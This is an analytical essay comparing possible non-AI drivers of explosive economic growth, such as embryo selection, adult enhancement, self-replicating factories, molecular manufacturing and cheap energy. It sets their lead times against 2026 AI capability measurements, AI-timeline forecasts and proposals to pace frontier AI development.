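A larger population raises research input without any new biology. If population growth returned to its 1968 peak of 2.1% a year and the number of researchers kept pace, this would eventually raise income per person by 0.7% a year. Total output would then grow by 2.8% a year, slightly less than it does now. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) also treats population growth as the fundamental driver of long-run growth, although in its model the effect can reverse under unusual assumptions about research.

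In principle, births alone could raise growth past the lower threshold. If population doubled every ten years, total output would grow by about 9% a year, but income per person would grow by only 2.3%. That would require women to have about ten children each, and every child would need around twenty years of food and schooling before adding to output.

Birth rates are falling. The average woman in high-income countries has fewer than two children, too few to keep the population constant without immigration. If the number of researchers shrinks steadily, technology approaches a ceiling. By Jones's formula, if technology is improving by 1% a year and the number of researchers then falls by 1% a year, technology will never be more than 59% better than at the start. *The End of Economic Growth?* describes a model in which even an ideal government can get stuck in this decline if it waits too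 long to support higher birth rates. Renewed population growth might therefore prevent a slowdown without speeding up growth.

Countries could increase research faster by using the talent they already have. Only one or two people in every thousand work in research. Jones estimates that as China, India and other countries develop, the extra researchers could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth over a century. Women made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and less than 12% in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers women face could add up to 0.3 points a year for a century.

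The Finnish data suggest that talent goes to waste even where university is free. In the statistical model, having a father in the top 5% of earners rather than the poorest fifth raises a man's chance of inventing, and the increase is more than three times as large for a man with an IQ in the top 5% as for a man of average IQ. Finding talented people from poor families takes better schools and perhaps a decade or two. The feedback loop is weak, however, because the number of such people is limited.

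### Changing adults

Adults who enhanced themselves would not have to wait for children to grow up. *The biological intelligence explosion* describes researchers who use gene therapy to improve their own minds, then develop a better therapy and repeat the process. If each round took five years, research ability would have to rise about 2.5-fold per round, or by about 23 IQ points, to add 6 percentage points to growth. Only the researchers would need treatment, so the loop could affect growth long before most people had received the therapy.

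Nobody has raised a healthy adult's intelligence by gene therapy. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by correcting a single DNA letter in his liver cells. The liver is easy to reach, and changing some of its cells can be enough. To raise intelligence, a therapy would probably have to make hundreds of changes in billions of brain cells, and the immune system tends to attack the viruses that carry such therapies. Many genetic variants may also affect intelligence while the brain is forming, so changing them later might not help, just as iodine prevents brain damage in the womb but can't undo it in an adult.

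Pearce gives an example of the side effects. Joe Tsien and colleagues reported in 1999 that mice with extra copies of one gene learned better, but the mice later proved more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests countering this with another genetic change, and expects people to experiment on themselves without official approval. He accepts that proper trials would take decades. A five-year cycle would therefore mean starting each round before anyone knew the long-term effects of the last.

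Drugs meant to improve thinking work within hours, and people can already buy them, but their effects on healthy adults are small. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined many trials and found average improvements of 0.12 standard deviations from modafinil and 0.21 from methylphenidate, equivalent to about two and three IQ points respectively. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave such drugs to 40 people solving hard puzzles and found that they tried harder but worked less effectively. If every researcher gained three IQ points, technology would eventually be about 4% more advanced, little more than one year's growth at today's rate. Taking the drug again would not add another three points, so it does not create a feedback loop.

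Brain implants have helped people with paralysis most. Francis Willett and colleagues (2023) reported an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak clearly produce 62 words a minute. A healthy person would gain nothing from it, because ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimate that human thought and action proceed at only about 10 bits per second, far slower than the senses take in information. If they are right, a faster connection to a computer would help little, because the limit is in the brain.

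An implant that directly improved thinking or memory would be more useful. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) stimulated the memory centre of epilepsy patients with patterns recorded when they had remembered something correctly, and the patients' scores on short-term memory tests rose by more than a third. The patients already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and many had memory problems, so the result is weak evidence about healthy researchers.

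New implants need surgery and years of trials, so a turn of this loop would probably also take at least five years and need the same 2.5-fold gain. An implant might achieve that by passing difficult problems to a computer to solve, but then most of the gain would come from the computer, and the loop would depend on AI.

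## Machines, factories and energy systems that build more of themselves

Factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but a child takes decades to become a worker or a researcher. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson bases a forecast on this difference. Extra machines are of little use without extra workers, whose numbers grow slowly. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, Hanson thinks the economy might double every month or so.

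80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories produce about twice as much. This loop therefore avoids the diminishing returns that weaken research-based loops. Its cycle is also short. Machines that could copy themselves in a year could increase in number by 9% a year even if people used 90% of their output for other things.

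Nobody has built a set of machines that can do this without people, although engineers have had designs for one since the 1940s.

### From von Neumann's machine to a factory on the Moon

An old objection to self-copying machines is that each would have to contain a full description of itself, including a description of that description, and so on without end. The mathematician John von Neumann avoided this by using the description twice, first as instructions for building the new machine and then as something to copy into it. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes his machine as moving about in a "sea" of spare parts with a tape of instructions. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one specified on the tape, and throws it back if not. After assembling a second machine, it copies the tape onto the new machine's blank one and switches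 the new machine on.

Von Neumann also proved that patterns can copy themselves on a grid whose squares can each be in 29 states. Umberto Pesavento published a slightly modified version that worked on a computer in 1995. Von Neumann didn't say how long the physical machine would take to copy itself, and in any case its most difficult parts are supplied ready-made.

Physical machines designed to copy themselves have also needed parts they could not make. Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues (2005) built a robot out of four motorised cubes that assembled a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes, but people had to supply the finished cubes. The first version of RepRap, a 3D printer designed to print its own parts, could make half of its plastic parts but no metal parts or electronics, according to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016). *Mechanical Self-replication*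 (2024) presents a design for a system of 19 small machines that would sort, copy and assemble eight types of block. The design is intended to show that self-replication is a tractable problem, and is not a working machine.

In 1980 a NASA summer study considered the harder task of making parts from local soil. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a 100-ton "seed" factory for the Moon. Mining robots would dig up soil, and paving robots would melt it into a floor with focused sunlight. Other sections would extract chemical elements, make parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The factory would produce 100 tons of its own components a year, a figure the designers chose as a trial value.

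If each factory worked alone to copy itself, there would be 512 factories after ten years, including one year for setup. Factories that worked together on each copy would finish it sooner and could then help with the next one. Freitas and Zachary calculate that these factories could produce about a million tons a year after ten years and 4 billion tons a year after 18, roughly as much as all human industry at the time.

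An earlier NASA working group had compared ways to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. It estimated that, starting with 100 tons of machinery, an ordinary factory would need 6,000 years and a self-copying one less than 20 (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). NASA's leadership changed in 1981, and the new managers did not fund even the first demonstration, in which a computer with mechanical arms would have assembled another from ready-made sections. A later proposal, *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, which nobody has built either, would land as little as 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years. People would control the equipment remotely at first, and it would only gradually become able to make all its own parts.

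### Molecular manufacturing

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1981 that machines could build objects by placing molecules in exact positions. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes a design for a desktop factory weighing about one kilogram, with ten stages that each assemble larger pieces than the last. If the factory could make all its own components, it could copy itself in about an hour. With enough energy and raw material, one factory would then become nearly 17 million within a day.

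Small machines are fast because their parts move shorter distances. A part a millionth of the size can repeat its motion a million times as often. Freitas and Merkle give the example of a tiny mechanical arm, designed by Drexler and made of about 4 million atoms. If it placed a million atoms a second, it could assemble its own weight in four seconds.

Progress towards such machines has been slow. In 1989, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, at a temperature near absolute zero. Nobody has made an arm that builds useful objects atom by atom, let alone a factory of them. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* states that earlier proposals lacked the detail needed to judge how difficult they were. It calculates a factory's size, power and speed from the properties of a basic molecular fabricator, which does not yet exist.

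The chemist Richard Smalley argued that molecular manufacturing would never work, because a mechanical "finger" made of atoms would be too thick and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that enzymes build molecules without such fingers. Living cells show that molecular machinery can copy itself quickly, since some bacteria divide every 20 minutes. Brewers have used self-copying yeast for thousands of years. But cells work in water and make a narrow range of products, so they are weak evidence that a desktop factory could make solar panels or engines. Molecular manufacturing also has the least working hardware of any candidate, although it has the shortest cycle time.

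### Closure: making every part

Engineers define a system's closure as the share of its own needs that it can supply. Freitas and Merkle divide closure into matter, energy and information, where information includes control of the whole process. A national economy comes close to complete closure because its factories and workers can together build more factories. Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit turned ore, coal and rubber into finished cars and made nearly every part itself. But it did not build more factories like itself, and tens of thousands of people worked there.

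A smaller system has trouble because each machine needs other machines to make its parts. Suppose a design has 1,000 kinds of part, and making them requires machines with 500 further kinds, which require 250 more. If this pattern continues, the list ends at about 2,000 kinds. If each kind of part required one new kind on average, the list would never end. Simpler raw materials make the problem worse because, according to *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022), a system usually has to be more complex to use them, and a more complex system is harder to copy.

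Around 1980, studies of manufacturing in space concluded that factories there could make 90 to 96% of what they needed. Engineers call the parts that must be brought in "vitamin parts", because the human body can't make its own vitamin C either. Microchips are the standard example, since it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of them.

Even factories that make 96% of their own parts by weight (96% closure) may not sustain exponential growth. Suppose a 100-ton factory can copy itself every year but needs four tons of chips and bearings from outside for each copy, and suppliers can send 40 tons a year in total. The number of factories doubles each year for four years, to 16. After that, the suppliers can support only ten new factories a year, so there are 176 after 20 years, compared with about a million under complete closure.

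Robot makers face a limit of this kind in the supply of parts. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They compare the parts each robot needs with the world's output of those parts. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, would run out at about 500,000 humanoids a year. If there were enough reducers, the supply of torque sensors and position encoders would limit production to about 1.25 million a year.

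Denain and Rivière think strong demand could ease these limits, raising the output of reducers 10- to 30-fold in a few years. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, they think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Ten million robots running around the clock would work about as many hours as 44 million people, roughly 1% of the world's workforce.

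### Automating 90% of the work

Labour can also be an input that a self-replicating system has to get from outside. In the 1970s the American manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand had a computer-controlled system of six machine tools that could make about 500 different parts. Freitas and Zachary report that three operators and a supervisor ran the system, whereas ordinary machines would have required about 30 operators.

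Automating 90% of the work in every industry would let the same workforce run ten times as much equipment, but any more would stand idle for lack of staff. If people still do a share h of the work, output can rise to 1/h times its starting level before workers run out. The table ignores all other sources of growth.

| Work automated | Output when workers run out | Time to get there if output doubles every year | Time to get there at 9% a year |
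|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1 year | 8 years |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.3 years | 27 years |
| 95% | 20 times | 4.3 years | 35 years |
| 99% | 100 times | 6.6 years | 53 years |
| 100% | No limit from labour | – | – |

Only complete automation would permanently stop the supply of workers from limiting growth. But automating 95% of the work across the whole economy could support 9% growth for 35 years, or more than four doublings of output, which is long enough to count as a new growth mode. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses the same arithmetic and adds that people would probably have automated the last tasks by the time output had risen 20-fold.

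This helps explain why past automation did not have such an effect. If machines took over 90% of factory jobs in 50 years, output per factory worker rose by 4.7% a year. Manufacturing makes up about 16% of the world economy, so this added roughly 0.75 percentage points to world growth, and the familiar 3% figure already includes that contribution.

The table also assumes that anyone can do the remaining work. If that work is repairing chip-making equipment, and technicians need five years of training, former lorry drivers can't quickly take it over. If the number of technicians graduating each year grows by only 5% annually, the automated industries can't grow much faster than 5% for long, however many other people are looking for work.

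### How fast could automated industry double?

Von Neumann also worked out how to calculate the maximum growth rate of an economy that reinvests everything it makes. Damon Binder applies this method to American data in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Government tables list what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and other data show how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. If there were only one industry, and its $100 million of equipment produced $60 million of new equipment a year after replacing what wore out, its stock of equipment would grow by 60% a year. The full calculation finds the mix of industries that grows fastest.

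Binder starts with free labour and adds obstacles one at a time.

| Added to the calculation | Doubling time with today's working hours | Doubling time with plants staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
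| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Even the slowest of these cases is far above the lower threshold. Today's economy grows much more slowly because Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without people to staff them.

The estimates describe an economy already reorganised for growth, in which machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% today. That reorganisation would take several years, and Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four. The calculation also measures physical output rather than gross world product. An economy that doubled its output of steel and excavators every year might grow more slowly in value, because these goods would become cheaper.

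Some readers think the tables hide a bottleneck. A commenter on the first part suggested that advanced chip factories, which are very complex and slow to build, might prevent yearly doubling, if not at first then by the fourth doubling. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs and that extra spending can make up for long delays, but had not studied the question in detail. Binder also holds production methods fixed, which makes the growth estimate lower, because today's methods suit costly human workers and a robot economy would find faster ones. The person who shared Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the EA Forum thinks Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

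Other estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What doubles | Doubling time | Who does the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Zachary | A lunar factory | 1 year (trial value) | Computers on site, or people on Earth |
| Drexler's design | A desktop factory | 1 hour | People design it; the machine follows instructions |
| Hanson | The economy | About a month | AI as capable as people |
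| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) | Robots | Months | AI |
| Binder | American industry | 1 to 3 years | AI |
| Epoch AI, cited by 80,000 Hours | Output of goods and services | 2.6 years | AI, in robots that cost under $10,000 |
| Denain and Rivière | Yearly output of humanoid robots | 6 months (2022–2025) | People |
| Denain and Rivière | Yearly output of robotic arms | 8 years (2022–2025) | People |

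All the estimates for a whole economy assume that AI does the mental work. Of the four estimates that don't assume this, two are for a lunar factory and a desktop factory that exist only on paper, and two are for robot production in factories that people run. Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or publicity.

### Is full automation possible without human-level AI?

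In the 2020 forum discussion of non-AI routes to faster growth, one participant proposed automating all of manufacturing, crediting the idea to Hanson. The participant suggested that this would need advanced AI but not human-level AI, and so might come well before it. Hanson's article only partly supports this. He names factory-made labour as the likely cause of the next jump in growth, and expects it before any "intelligence explosion" of machines that improve their own minds. But he ties the timing to the arrival of "artificial intelligence as capable as humans".

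A self-copying industry could plausibly work without human-level machine intelligence. It would need machines that can build, machine parts and assemble them, but not ones that can practise law or look after children. Engineers could freeze the design, so the machines would repeat known tasks instead of inventing anything. They could also simplify those tasks, for example by using a few standard parts and keeping people off the site. Fruit flies reproduce in a week or two without understanding how they do it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses their speed as an indication of how fast industry might grow at its peak.

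But evolution took billions of years to produce a process that reliable, and existing factories depend on people whenever something unexpected happens, such as a supplier sending the wrong steel, a pipe leaking behind a wall, or the ground under a new building turning out to be soft. The person who asked the forum question thought that such work needs general knowledge and constant replanning, and that a collection of narrow programs able to do all of it would itself amount to general AI.

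Past attempts also support the sceptics. In 1980 the Japanese company FANUC announced a factory where robots would make other robots, with 100 people in charge and less than a tenth of the usual workforce. Its robots have made robots ever since, but FANUC still employs thousands of people, and the world's output of robotic arms takes eight years to double. When Tesla tried to automate most of the assembly of its Model 3 car, production fell far behind schedule. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted in 2018 that "excessive automation" had been a mistake.

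Binder points out that capable robot hardware already exists. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. Industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human ones, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program each movement in advance. Remote control doesn't solve this problem, because each arm then needs a human operator.

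Factories therefore probably could not run and copy themselves without AI close to human level at physical work and practical problem-solving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that chip production will be the last part of AI development that machines take over, after software and chip design, because it involves such varied physical work. A self-copying industry might still come before machines can do every human job, but it would depend on AI, so it would at best be a borderline case of a feedback loop other than AI.

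### Solar panels and batteries

Making energy equipment can form a feedback loop even when people still do the work. As manufacturers make more solar panels, they find cheaper ways to make them, and lower prices attract more buyers. According to Our World in Data, the inflation-adjusted price of panels fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, or by about 20% each time the total capacity ever installed doubled. Chinese factories sold panels for about $0.10 per watt in 2024, though many lost money at that price.

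Batteries have followed a similar curve. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik (2021) found that the price of lithium-ion cells fell by about 97% between 1991 and 2018, or, again, about 20% for each doubling of production. BloombergNEF put the average price of a complete battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, less than a tenth of the price in 2010.

Solar installation has grown fast. The industry association SolarPower Europe counted 597 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide in 2024, a third more than in 2023, which brought the total to about 2,200 gigawatts. Solar panels supplied 6.9% of the world's electricity that year, according to the research group Ember, and their output had doubled in three years. The International Energy Agency reports that annual demand for batteries reached one terawatt-hour in 2024.

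A solar installation takes about one year to generate the energy used to make it, the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems estimates, and it lasts 25 years or more. If panels needed only energy, solar power could double nearly every year from its own output, but they also need glass, silicon, steel, wiring, land and labour. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of a large solar plant at $691 per kilowatt in 2024. At typical levels of sunshine, and with electricity selling for 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plant takes about nine years to earn back that cost. If owners reinvested all their income and replaced worn-out panels, solar power would double only about every ten years. It has grown faster because the rest of the economy also invests in it.

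Cheaper panels shorten that cycle, but further price cuts alone can't shorten it much more, because panels at $0.10 per watt make up only about a seventh of a plant's cost. Their effect on total output is also limited. Suppose a country spends 8% of its income on energy of all kinds, and solar power and batteries eventually halve that bill. The country gains 4% of its income, equal to 16 months of growth at 3% a year. Spread over 20 years, that adds 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

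New uses for cheap energy, such as removing salt from seawater or making fuel from air and water, would add to that gain. But the solar loop, like the computing loop, makes one input much cheaper without supplying more of the others.

If machines did replace workers, energy would matter much more to growth. Binder models an automated economy with plants staffed day and night and no delays. Output doubles every 0.9 years on fossil fuels and every 1.5 years on solar power with four hours of battery storage. Growth is slower on solar because solar plants need more equipment to produce the same energy. Binder agrees with a commenter that four hours of storage is not enough, so the real gap would be wider. Cheaper solar panels and batteries would not bring about an automated economy, but they would make one grow considerably faster.

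### Fusion and asteroid mining

A fusion plant would run on cheap, plentiful fuel, but the main expense would be the reactor, turbines and power lines. In the same calculation, an economy that ran on ordinary nuclear reactors, which also use little fuel, would double every 1.4 years, hardly faster than one on solar power. Fusion plants would have to be much cheaper to build than today's reactors to allow faster growth. The technology is also at an early stage. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

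The vast amounts of metal in asteroids would do little to speed up growth, because metal supply is not what limits the economy. Binder puts all mining at about 1% of American output, so free minerals would be worth about four months of ordinary growth. Even in the automated economy, needing 20 times as much equipment to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc would lower the growth rate by only about 5%. Bringing metal from space would also be extremely expensive today. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission cost about a billion dollars and brought back 122 grams of an asteroid in 2023. Space resources would become more valuable if industry had already grown many times larger and was running short of materials or sunlight on Earth.

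## Which could come first: lead times compared with AI forecasts

A loop that could triple world growth by 2065 comes first only if human-level machine intelligence arrives after that. In 2026, AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected.

### AI at the end of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model fails half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours, by autumn 2028.

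The measurement of AI time horizons has known flaws, but they do little to change the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that models get from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress was therefore less impressive than it looked, but today's models are well past that range. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

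A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's is about 12 minutes. METR's measurement at 80% only reached three hours in April, so the extrapolation exaggerates the gap, but a large gap would remain if the measurement were used instead.

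The *Remote Labor Index* comes closer to measuring ordinary paid work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for its newest model. That is a large gain in 13 months, but the model still fails on most projects, and the index includes no physical work.

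AI is also speeding up AI research. METR, which had unusually close access to Anthropic, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't check these findings well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

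### Forecasts and their definitions

Forecasters disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, gives a median of three years for general AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's report on Anthropic. As recently as August, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that AI would fully replace human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now expect this to happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

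An older and much larger survey used the definition closest to human-level machine intelligence. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

| Source | What the forecast covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces all human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
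| Lifland and colleagues | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI replaces a company's software engineers | Median mid-2028 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | General AI | Median about 2029 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Median 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can fully automate every occupation | Median 2116 |

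The last two dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The gap suggests that many researchers had no firm view and that the question's wording affected their answers.

Surveys of this kind have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set with million-dollar rewards, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics underestimated AI the most, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

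This is a good reason to favour the earlier dates in the table, but not to assume that every forecast is too slow. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March it was already about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, though it was measured on harder tasks. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on output or employment yet.

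The fast forecasts are mostly about work done at a computer. If AI can do all white-collar work in 2028, and robots take another four years to do physical work as well and as cheaply as people, human-level machine intelligence arrives in 2032. The comparisons below use 2032 as the fast date and the survey's 2047 as the slow one.

### Lead times for the other candidates

The years in this table are rough estimates of the earliest plausible dates. They assume that the technology works, governments allow it and people adopt it quickly, so the real dates would almost certainly be later.

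| Candidate | Main steps remaining | Working technology | Cycle time | World growth above 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among a couple's embryos | None | Now | 25 years | Never by itself |
| Laboratory breeding or large-scale editing of embryos | Usable eggs and sperm from stem cells, animal tests, first births, near-universal use | About 2038 | 25 years | About 2065 |
| More people | About ten children per woman | Now | 20–25 years | About 2050 |
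| Gene therapy or implants for healthy adults | A treatment that makes healthy people much abler, long trials | About 2045 | 5 years | About 2065 |
| Self-copying factories | Machines that can handle repairs, faulty supplies and varied building work | About 2030, with AI near human level | 1–3 years | About 2035, with AI |
| Molecular manufacturing | A machine that builds useful objects from atoms, then a factory of them | About 2050 | Hours to days | About 2055 |
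| Cheap energy | Cheaper storage, or a working fusion plant | Now, for solar | About 10 years | Never by itself |
| Better institutions and catch-up growth | Successful reforms in most poorer countries at once | Now | About 10 years | About 2035, for some two decades |

The date for laboratory breeding assumes that the first baby from laboratory-made eggs or sperm is born in 2033, as forecast. Getting repeated selection to work within another five years would be fast. If nearly every baby born from 2040 onwards gained more than 100 IQ points, the first of them would start work around 2063, and growth could pass 9% about two years later. If parents waited to see how the first children turned out, the date would move to the 2080s.

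Even if a perfect technology were available tomorrow, a child conceived in 2027 would not start a research career until around 2050, three years after the survey's median date for human-level machine intelligence.

Adults could start using an enhancement immediately, but at the returns to research that economists have measured, growth would get most of the way to 9% only after about 20 years of repeated large gains in research ability. The date for molecular manufacturing is the least certain and could easily be wrong by decades, because nobody has built even the first component.

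Catch-up growth could come earliest of the candidates that don't need AI. But it would be a spurt rather than a new growth mode, and it would require most poorer countries at once to grow as fast as China did in its fastest years.

### Has any loop moved world growth yet?

World output grew 3.5% in 2025 and the IMF expects 3.1% in 2026, so no loop has yet raised growth above its usual range. Most of the candidates are still far too small to do so. For example, even at $100,000 each, the 16,000 humanoid robots made in 2025 would be worth $1.6 billion, or about 1/75,000 of the roughly $120 trillion world economy.

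AI companies are also small, but they are growing quickly. According to Todd, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, less than a thousandth of world output. 80,000 Hours estimates that the leading AI companies' revenue is growing four- to fivefold a year. If the two companies' revenue kept quadrupling each year and all of it were new output, it would add about one percentage point to world growth between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and about four points the year after.

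That probably won't happen on schedule, because some of the revenue will replace other spending, and nearly every industry that grows this fast slows down before it becomes a large part of the economy. But none of the other loops is on course to be visible in world growth within a few years.

### Could growth speed up before general AI?

Paul Christiano expects AI to speed up growth before any machine can do everything people do, because computers could take over mental work piece by piece, as engines took over physical work. Productivity could then rise in many industries at once. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

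A table in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* shows that researchers disagree about how fast AI will make the economy grow. Paul Christiano expects full doublings of output on the way to explosive growth, each taking around a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects AI to improve so abruptly that there are no significant doublings before explosive growth. Robin Hanson expects a new steady growth rate, with output doubling every few weeks or months, and sceptics expect doublings to take years or longer.

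Partial automation could produce a boom, but perhaps not a lasting one. If AI did all the work that people now do at computers, and that work earns half of all wages, output could double before the economy ran out of people for the other half. That would allow about eight years of growth at 9%. In Erdil and Besiroglu's growth condition, reproducible inputs would then account for about 60% of production, short of the 68% needed for growth to keep speeding up. Robots that did a modest share of physical work would make up the difference. Growth could therefore pass 9% before human-level machine intelligence, but because of AI rather than another feedback loop.

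The timing depends on how quickly firms adopt AI. 80,000 Hours describes a slower path, on which AI, chips and robots gradually speed up the economy over 5 to 20 years, and a faster one, on which AI research speeds up within 3 to 12 months while daily life looks much the same. On the faster path, human-level machine intelligence might arrive before economic growth noticeably changes.

Some people who study AI think world output is a poor measure of how near advanced AI is, because output rises only after firms have bought a technology and reorganised around it. Output may dip while they pay for the change. By 1700, European empires ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world growth did not clearly speed up until the nineteenth century. Similarly, AI could become powerful enough to decide the world's future while the world economy was still growing by 3% a year.

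Christiano replies that companies can release AI products much faster than older technologies, so these products should affect output before much better models replace them. The evidence so far fits the objection better, because AI can now do two fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index while world growth remains ordinary. So slow growth today is not evidence that other loops have decades to catch up.

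### When AI speeds up another loop

AI might also speed up development of the other technologies. 80,000 Hours cites a paper that found that scientists who used AI produced about 30% more papers in 2024 than similar scientists who didn't. Much better AI tools could work out which genetic variants affect intelligence, or how to give laboratory-made eggs the right chemical marks.

AI tools would give genetics only limited help, because most of the delay comes after laboratory breeding works. If AI cut the time needed to develop laboratory breeding from 11 years to one, growth could pass 9% in about 2055 instead of 2065. The same tools would also speed up AI research.

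Better AI could help factories much more, because their cycle is short and AI could supply the main thing they lack, the ability to deal with unexpected problems. But any faster growth would then be part of an AI boom.

Molecular manufacturing is harder to classify. If an AI system designed a molecular factory that copied itself by following fixed instructions, the loop would run without AI once someone had built the first factory, so it would count as a non-AI loop that AI had started. An AI system able to solve problems that chemists have failed to solve for 40 years would probably be close to human level in most other respects, so such a loop might start only a short time before human-level machine intelligence arrived.

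### How long AI would have to stop

In 2026, people in the AI industry began to ask for slower progress. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. In September, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two".

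In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to develop later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version and has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
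|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
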